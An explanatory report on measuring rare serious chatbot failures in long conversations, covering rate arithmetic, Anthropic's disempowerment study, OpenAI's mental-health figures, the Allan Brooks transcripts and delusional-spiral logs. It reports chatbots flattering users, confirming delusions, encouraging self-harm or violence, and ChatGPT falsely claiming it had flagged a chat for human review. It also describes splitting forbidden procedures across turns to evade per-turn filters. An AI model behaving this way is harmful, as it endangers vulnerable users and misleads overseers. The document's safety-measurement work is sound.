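# Measuring rare, serious failures of language models in long conversations

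## What a serious failure in a long conversation is, and why short tests miss it

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chat models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people's messages. The most common way to test a model is with a benchmark, in which it answers each of a fixed set of questions once and receives a score. But people often exchange dozens or even hundreds of messages with these models in one conversation, about their health, their marriages or the neighbours they suspect of spying on them, and a model that scores well on a benchmark can still go badly wrong during such a conversation.

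In a well-known early case from February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had a long conversation with Microsoft Bing's chat model, which was code-named Sydney. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) recounts that Sydney began as an ordinary helpful assistant. It talked of hacking and spreading misinformation only after a series of probing questions, so a test made up of single questions could not have reproduced the exchange.

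### How a conversation reaches the model

Burden and colleagues define a conversation as an alternating sequence u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂, … uₙ, mₙ, where u₁ is the user's first message and m₁ is the model's reply to it. A message and its reply make up one turn. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude, the interface is stateless, so the program sends the whole conversation so far with every new message, and the model processes all of it again. (A trial feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers between turns, so the program doesn't have to resend it.) Programmers can also write the earlier replies themselves, which lets a tester start the model at turn 40 of a conversation that never took place.

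The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the likeliest token, but the same request often still produces different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because the server handles many people's requests in batches. The batch size changes with traffic, which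 changes the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers. When the researchers stopped that order from depending on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The Queens example is harmless, but it shows how a test can miss a rare failure. Each reply is one draw from a distribution, so a tester who draws only once will almost certainly miss a branch that appears in 8 of 1,000 replies.

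Each sampled reply also becomes part of the input to every later turn. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied the effects of this in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They had GPT-5.2 generate replies and used a second model to flag those that an earlier reply had led astray, an effect they call context pollution. In one conversation, the user asked for code for one method of mapping data and later for a different method, and the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that belonged only to the first. The researchers then took the 96 flagged replies of the three most common kinds, replaced all the earlier replies with filler text of the same length, and generated the flagged replies again. All 96 errors disappeared. A few probably would have disappeared anyway when the replies were regenerated,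 but it is unlikely that all 96 would have, so the errors depended on the content of the earlier replies rather than their length. Most of the errors in that study were mundane, but serious failures become part of the input in the same way. If a reply affirms a delusion at turn 12, the model receives that affirmation as input at turn 13.

### What counts as a failure

A reader can recognize some failures from a single reply. If a model gives out a recipe for a poison, the reader needs to see only that reply, or at most the message before it as well.

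Other failures exist only in the pattern across turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines these formally. It considers a safety filter that scores the risk of each turn separately, from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm above some threshold. A conversation has a pattern-only failure if it breaks the policy as a whole, every turn scores below the threshold, and a scorer with access to the history would cross its own threshold at some point. The paper's simplest example is a user who breaks a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they give the procedure. The definition depends on the filter, since a sharper one would catch some of these conversations turn by turn, and they would no longer count as pattern-only failures.

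A long conversation can go seriously wrong without an attacker. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes a group of them in which the model wrote ready-to-send romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users adopted the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. The problem is the repetition, since helping someone with one awkward message is an ordinary favour. A harmful pattern can also span separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a related request that looks innocent on its own. A study that examines transcripts one at a time cannot count these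 cases.

A serious failure is a reply or a pattern of replies that could cause grave harm, such as affirming a delusion or giving dangerous instructions. Most errors are not serious, and only the gravest failures are "catastrophic". Sharma and colleagues use a four-step scale, from none to severe, to rate a conversation's potential to leave the user with false beliefs, which they call reality distortion potential. Letting a mistaken statistic pass is rated "mild", while telling the user they are right about a government plot is rated "severe". Both leave the user with something false, but only the second might lead them to act in a way that wrecks their life. We define serious failures by the harm they could cause because transcripts seldom show what the user did next. For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential rather than actual harm.

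The judge is the person or program that applies the definition and classifies each transcript as containing the failure or not. In a study of a million transcripts, it is nearly always another language model. Judges make mistakes, so the share of conversations they flag can differ from the base rate, which is the share that actually contain the failure.

### Three ways to state a rate

Huang and colleagues found context pollution in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations (39.3%). Both rates are accurate and describe the same errors in the same transcripts. The second is the conversation-level failure rate, which is the share of conversations that contain at least one failure. It depends heavily on conversation length, so it means little unless the length is also reported.

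A rate can also be measured per user over a period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The choice of unit therefore changes the rate by a factor of seven in the first case and five in the second. All of these figures count signs in users and don't measure how well the model replied.

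The per-user rate is the hardest to obtain because it requires following people across conversations, but some harms can't be measured any other way. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists loneliness, emotional dependence and the slow loss of skills among the effects of prolonged use, while research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on what is visible within one session. Someone who grows dependent over six months may never have had a conversation that looks alarming.

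A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they are counted. Exposure can be measured in turns, conversations or user-weeks. Rates that use different units of exposure can be compared only after converting them to the same unit.

### Small risks over many turns and many uses

The simplest conversion goes from turns to conversations. Let *p* be the probability of a failure at any one turn. The turn passes without one with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* turns in a row pass without one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

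1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each turn carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in a 100-turn conversation is 0.995%, or about 1 in 100. Testing single replies can therefore make the risk look negligible when it isn't for people who have long conversations with the model.

The formula assumes that every turn is equally risky and that turns are independent. Real conversations break both assumptions. The risk may rise as a conversation goes on, and failures tend to cluster because each reply depends on earlier ones. Huang and colleagues' totals allow a rough check. Their conversations averaged 4.9 replies, and at 14.3% per reply the formula predicts pollution in about 53% of conversations. They found it in 39%. Some of the gap may be due to the conversations having different lengths, but the affected ones also averaged 1.8 polluted replies, compared with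 about 1.3 expected if replies were independent. Such clustering makes the formula overestimate how many conversations contain a failure, while a risk that rises with length makes it underestimate that number if *p* comes from the opening turns.

Part of this reasoning holds even if the turns are not independent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for safety over many turns, uses the union bound, a standard result that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at the separate turns, however those turns depend on each other. In the example, the sum is 100 times 1 in 10,000, so the probability is at most 1%. But each turn's probability has to be an average over the histories that conversations have actually reached by then, and a figure measured on opening messages does not provide that. Analysts who want to drop the assumption of constant risk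 usually work with the hazard, the probability that the first failure comes at a given turn if none has come before.

The same arithmetic applies to uses of a product. If a model is used a million times a day and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it fails once a day on average, or about 365 times a year. The chance of at least one failure is 63% in a day and 99.9% in a week. Yet a developer who tried the model 10,000 times before release would have had only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is easier to defend across different people's chats than within a conversation, because one stranger's chat does not affect another's. However, a faulty update or a trick that spreads on social media could affect thousands of people at once.

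Deployment scale, the number of conversations that a released model handles, can be far larger than a million a day. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, and they note that this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot that handles 100 million. Their rate comes from one week of one company's product, so the 76,000 figure only illustrates the possible scale.

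### Four gaps in a short benchmark

Burden and colleagues write the overall risk of a model as a sum over kinds of user, the conversations those users have, and the model's outputs in those conversations. Each term is the probability of that user, conversation and output, multiplied by the harm the output does. They consider the sum impossible to compute in practice, since nobody knows the distributions. It is still useful for seeing what a short benchmark leaves out, because the benchmark replaces each distribution with something much narrower. These gaps are separate, so a developer who asks a million single questions closes only one of them.

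A benchmark has too few conversations to reliably reveal rare failures. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a model in use may process billions of queries a day. For example, a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, could fail in all of several thousand attempts during testing, then work once when people try it a million times after release.

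Short tests also have too few turns to catch failures that appear only late in a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it might give an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

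How much a short test misses varies by model. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranked models on both single requests and continuing conversations. The two rankings agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.73), but one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, came third on single requests and eighth in conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models against a persistent hostile user with two harmful goals, and reports safe-response rates that were high on the first turn and as low as 15% later. Longer conversations do not always make models worse, however. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni put yes-or-no questions to three small models after lead-ins of up to 20 turns, and found effects that asking the questions alone would not have revealed. In eleven of the twelve combinations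 of model and type of lead-in, accuracy held steady or improved as the lead-in grew. In the twelfth, where the lead-in nudged the model Qwen2.5 towards the wrong answer, accuracy fell with length, and the model answered "I don't know" less often.

Short tests also miss failures because they often sample only one reply per prompt. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 2%, a benchmark that samples the prompt once will pass it as safe 98 times out of 100.

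In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found many prompts that fail only on some draws, and concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk. But single draws averaged over a large set of prompts do give an unbiased failure rate. They don't show which prompts carry the risk, or whether it is spread thinly over many prompts or concentrated in a few. Testing a conversation once misses even more, because one draw at each of twenty turns follows a single path through a tree with a vast number of branches.

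Finally, test users are unlike real ones. Long conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect, so testers often rely on a user simulator, a language model or script that plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same set of tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style and without realistic frustration, which made the tasks easier for the model under test than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as politer than real ones and more inclined to ask questions. A real user who has not slept for two nights might contradict himself, lose his temper and return to the same demand eleven times. A simulator given the same story may explain the problem clearly, thank the model and accept the first sensible answer.

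Both studies concern practical tasks that a model does for a user, so applying their findings to people in distress is a plausible guess. Tests can also overstate how often models fail. OpenAI deliberately fills its mental-health tests with conversations that are likely to draw out bad replies. This makes the tests good at finding failures, but OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

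## How often real conversations go seriously wrong

Most chatbot conversations are private, so evidence about failures in real use comes mainly from the companies that run the chatbots and from users who share their own logs. The companies can count failures across millions of people but publish few details. The donated logs are extremely detailed, but they come from a small number of people, most of whom came forward because something had gone badly wrong.

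### One week of conversations on Claude.ai

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group published an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it risks giving the user false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user lets the model make moral judgements for him, for example by asking whether he is a good person and accepting the answer. It has action distortion potential if the user lets the model make decisions that ought to depend on his own values, such as whether to leave a partner and what to write to them.

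Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on all three scales, from none to severe. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and a model summarized each group, which let the researchers study patterns without reading people's chats. The table shows the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

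| Form of distortion | What "severe" means | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The model confirms delusions or provides fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically outsources moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user outsources many decisions and actions across areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

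Chance has little effect on these rates because the sample is so large. The severe rate for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. Classifier errors matter much more. When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other, but this measure counts the two as agreeing even when Opus calls a conversation severe and a person would call it moderate. Moderate cases of reality distortion were about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus had rated one in ten of the truly moderate cases a level too high, more than half of its "severe" cases would have been moderate.

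The screening step introduces errors too, since it missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. It also deliberately removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a model should empower such users. The study therefore leaves out serious failures in which the model gives dangerous instructions to someone who wants to do harm.

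Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture rather than a set of precise estimates. I would be comfortable saying that somewhere around one in a thousand Claude.ai conversations that week had severe reality distortion potential, but I would be wary of any claim that depends on the estimate's second digit.

### Which conversations carried the risk

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart). The rate was roughly 5% for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use a product for. A companion app whose users talk mostly about their relationships could have a far higher rate than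 Claude.ai, even if it ran on the same model.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in about 1 in 2,500. The share of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential mostly rose with each of these ratings, so a test set of only calm, well-supported users would miss much of this risk.

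Reality distortion also tended to build up over a conversation. In the most common pattern, the user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user took the confirmation as evidence for a larger claim. In one group of conversations, which ran to 30 to 50 or more exchanges, users began with vague suspicions and ended with elaborate stories of organized stalking, while Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude mostly endorsed what the user already believed, or expressed certainty about things nobody could know, such as another person's secret thoughts. It seldom invented the false information itself.

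The other two forms usually stayed level, with users repeatedly asking for verdicts or scripts. These findings on trajectories are less direct than the rates, because Opus derived them from summaries of groups rather than from individual transcripts. They suggest that a safeguard needs to look at more than one exchange at a time. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and could miss patterns like these.

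### From potential harm to actual harm

The rates so far describe only the potential for disempowerment. A model might confidently confirm that a user's neighbours are spying on him, and the user might then forget about it. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched the conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs of what they call actualized disempowerment, where the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, or had done something he regretted. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no actualized cases for value judgements.

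Some of these people had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others had sent a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me". The first rate is about a tenth of the rate of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. The researchers think their rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to return to the same chat and say so. I agree that the rates are more likely to be too low than too high, but the classifier could also have mistaken fiction or bravado for a real event, and nobody contacted the users to check.

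User ratings are a poor substitute. On Claude.ai, where people can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it. A company that looked for delusional conversations among its complaints would therefore be likely to miss many of them.

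The study's only evidence about change over time comes from the same ratings data, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

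The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, whereas a new model should cause a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have led to fewer complaints about simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of what people rate. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and people who press a rating button are an unusual sample. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that Claude was getting worse, but it is a reason to repeat the measurement on ordinary traffic.

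### Users in distress are not the same as failures

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 instead measure signs of risk in users and their messages. Besides the shares for psychosis, mania and emotional attachment, the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users for the same month. At that scale, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, and the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania are about 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, partly because false alarms can greatly distort estimates of something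 so rare.

Those numbers count users in distress, not bad replies. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often the model responds badly to such messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If the model replied badly to 1% of those, the failure rate would be 1 in a million messages, and at 20% it would be 1 in 50,000. This calculation would still leave out people whose messages showed no signs that the classifier could detect.

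OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in real traffic, compared with the version from August 2025, but its announcement doesn't give the rate before or after the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people receiving undesired responses.

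OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. The admission is valuable because the company can see its own traffic, but it doesn't give a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem appears. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, so the system lets through content it should have blocked.

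Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This is encouraging, but like the figures from OpenAI's other hard test sets, it doesn't measure reliability in ordinary traffic. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further updates aimed at risk that emerges over time. Its 2026 test results are best read alongside other ways of reporting a failure rate.

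### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours over about three weeks, and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He eventually stopped believing this with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

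Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They are over a million words long. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT told Brooks he had found critical vulnerabilities in the internet, urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

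Adler also ran automated classifiers on a sample of 200 messages from the transcript. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed the classifiers earlier that year to study users' emotional well-being, and had released them publicly. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness.

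Chatbots often agree with people in ordinary use, so these percentages would need to be compared with the classifiers' results on conversations that went well. Still, a system that checked for long runs of flagged messages would have found plenty. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". According to Futurism, OpenAI had not said whether it was running them on live conversations.

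Two other channels that might have recorded the failure did not work either. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back with more detail and received a generic message about hallucinations. If a report this explicit can be mishandled, a count of user complaints will miss many less dramatic failures. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

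The case shows that a failure of this kind can happen to someone without a known vulnerability and continue for weeks, but not how common such failures are. Nolan cites researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported cases in which people fell into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. This counts only cases that reached researchers or the press, and there is no sensible number of users or conversations to divide it by to get a rate.

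### Logs from nineteen people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examines a larger group of such cases, using logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

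The researchers listed 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had the model Gemini 3 Flash look for each one in every message. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. For the most sensitive categories, two of the researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence. They didn't check the unflagged messages in the same way, so some cases were probably missed.

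Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage of the full paper gives the latter figure as 17%.

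These percentages measure how often a model replies badly once a user is in danger, which OpenAI's announcement does not report. Multiplying them by OpenAI's user figures to get a global failure rate would be a serious mistake, because Moore and colleagues recruited people whose conversations had gone wrong and excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. Someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts, received a good reply and called a friend would have had no reason to join the study. Bad replies are therefore almost certainly over-represented, and nobody knows by how much.

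For the same reason, the study can't establish which behaviours are warning signs. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Such claims might strongly predict harm, or they might also be common among heavy users of GPT-4o who came to no harm, in which case an alarm based on them would be useless. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar users who were fine. The team says its list describes what happened to these participants and should not be used as a test for delusional conversations in general.

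A sample chosen for harm is much better for showing how a failure unfolds than for estimating how often failures happen. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined how users and chatbots influenced each other in the chat logs of 19 users, which contained over 390,000 messages. Users had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot's delusional content, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, its earlier messages helped keep the delusion going. This is consistent with how a model processes its previous replies again at every turn. However, the evidence is observational, and a controlled experiment would have to edit the earlier replies and see whether the delusion faded.

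The logs are also useful for designing tests. A tester could start a model in the middle of a conversation based on one of these cases, then measure how often it fails to challenge the delusion. This would give a failure rate for that situation, but would not show how often real users get into it.

### The missing rate by conversation length

None of these sources contains a failure rate by conversation length across all users. The closest evidence is in the summaries by Sharma and colleagues, which describe groups of severe cases with 30, 100 or 200 exchanges. Calculating a rate would also require the number of conversations of those lengths in which nothing went wrong.

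The rate of severe cases in long conversations could vary widely depending on how common long conversations are. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 0.076% of conversations with severe reality distortion potential had more than 50 turns. If 2% of all conversations were that long, about 1 in 50 long conversations would be a severe case, compared with about 1 in 500 if 20% were that long.

Conversation length also varies widely, even among people who were harmed. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, the median conversation had 14 messages, while the mean works out to 82 because a few conversations were extremely long. A higher failure rate in long conversations wouldn't prove that length causes failures. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as others. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were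 already attached may have talked longer and brought up romance more often.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the conversations needed to calculate the rate of serious failures by conversation length. They could publish it without releasing anyone's messages, but their incentives are mixed. Adler has warned, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Those researchers would also need a random sample of uneventful conversations to calculate the rate by length.

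## How accuracy changes when a task is spread over many turns

Researchers without access to AI companies' data can give a model the same tasks in a single message and in pieces over several turns, then compare how often it gets them right each way. These experiments mostly count ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a broken program, because such mistakes are common and software can check for them.

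### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", short messages that each add one piece of information. One instruction is a maths problem in which Jay wants 60 snowballs for a snowball fight. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours.

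In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages mention the fight with his sister, his rate of work, the target of 60 snowballs and the melting. Once the model has the rate and the target, it can calculate an answer of 3 hours, which is wrong as soon as the user mentions the melting. The model should then start the calculation again. A model that patches its old answer might instead work out that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and reply "4.2 hours".

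GPT-4o proposed the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them. The researchers then recombined each set of shards into a single message and ran it ten times in the original order and ten times with the shards shuffled. They discarded any instruction whose average score fell below 80% of the original's.

In the split conversations, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits best and rephrasing it. The model under test gets no warning that more information is coming. Software scores each answer the model offers, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The model therefore often gets several attempts at a problem, while the single-message version allows only one.

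The researchers read 200 of these conversations and judged about 98% of them valid despite occasional errors by the simulated user or the software. This shows that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that it behaves like a real person.

Scores could drop in the split conversations because the instruction is spread over several turns or because it has been reworded. Laban and Hayashi therefore compared three conditions. In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction. In the concatenated condition, it receives all the shards at once as a bulleted list. In the split condition, it receives them one turn at a time. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

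| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

### The 39% drop

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on these six tasks and ran every instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Splitting the instruction lowered every model's score on every task, by 39% on average. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 90 to 55 counts as 39%. The strongest and weakest models lost about the same share of their scores.

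Some of the loss comes from rewording the instruction rather than from spreading it over turns. Scores in the concatenated condition averaged about 95% of those in the full condition, so rewording accounts for roughly an eighth of the total drop. Rewording matters more for some small models. OLMo-2-13B lost 13.5% from rewording alone and 49.5% in the split condition, so rewording accounts for more than a quarter of its drop. Filtering also limits the measured effect, because the researchers had already discarded the instructions whose scores fell most when reworded.

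In a smaller experiment, the researchers split each of 31 instructions into between one and eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two shards, and splitting the instructions further had little additional effect. The drop in reliability therefore seems to come from having to answer before receiving all the information, rather than from a small risk that accumulates with each turn.

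A translation task supports this explanation. When the user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, the same two models did about as well as when they received it all at once. A translation of the first two sentences is still correct after the next two arrive, but new information can make an earlier answer about Jay's snowballs wrong.

The models in this study are now old. Those with dated versions range from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to April 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash). The 39% figure may not hold for current models.

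### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score of 60 can mean that a model always solves 60% of the problems, or that it solves almost every problem about 60% of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi look at the distribution of scores S over repeated runs of the same instruction. They define

aptitude = P₉₀(S)

unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile, a score that the model exceeds in at most a tenth of its runs, and P₁₀ is the 10th percentile. Aptitude is therefore close to the model's best performance on that instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its good runs and its bad ones. The researchers calculate both for each instruction and then average over all instructions.

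Suppose a model attempts each of ten instructions ten times. If it always succeeds on six and always fails on the other four, its average is 60, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead succeeds in six or seven of the ten attempts on nine instructions, and always fails on the tenth, its average can still be 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

The actual results looked more like the second case. Splitting the instruction reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Most of the models could still solve most of the problems, but they succeeded much less consistently from one conversation to the next.

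Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate unreliability in the split condition. For GPT-4o, it reduced unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in the split condition, even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. A single different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Setting only the simulated user's temperature to 0 reduced unreliability in the split condition to 35.8, so some of the original spread came from the simulated user rather than the model.

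These measures don't capture rare failures. A model that fails a question in 5% of runs has 10th and 90th percentile scores of 100 and an unreliability of 0. A lower percentile would capture rarer failures, but estimating it would take far more than ten runs per instruction.

### Why models get lost

Laban and Hayashi propose four causes, the first of which is that models answer too early. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't control for the problem, so some of the difference may arise because models answer early on particular kinds of problem.

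Models also rely too much on their earlier attempts. Their answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last one was typically 20% to 300% longer than an answer to the full instruction. Even correct final Python programs were 27% longer on average, which suggests that the models had kept code they no longer needed.

The third cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summarizing task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. In the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

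Long replies also seem to lower accuracy, possibly because they contain more assumptions that the model later treats as facts from the user. This evidence is better controlled because it comes from comparing runs of the same model on the same instruction. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest.

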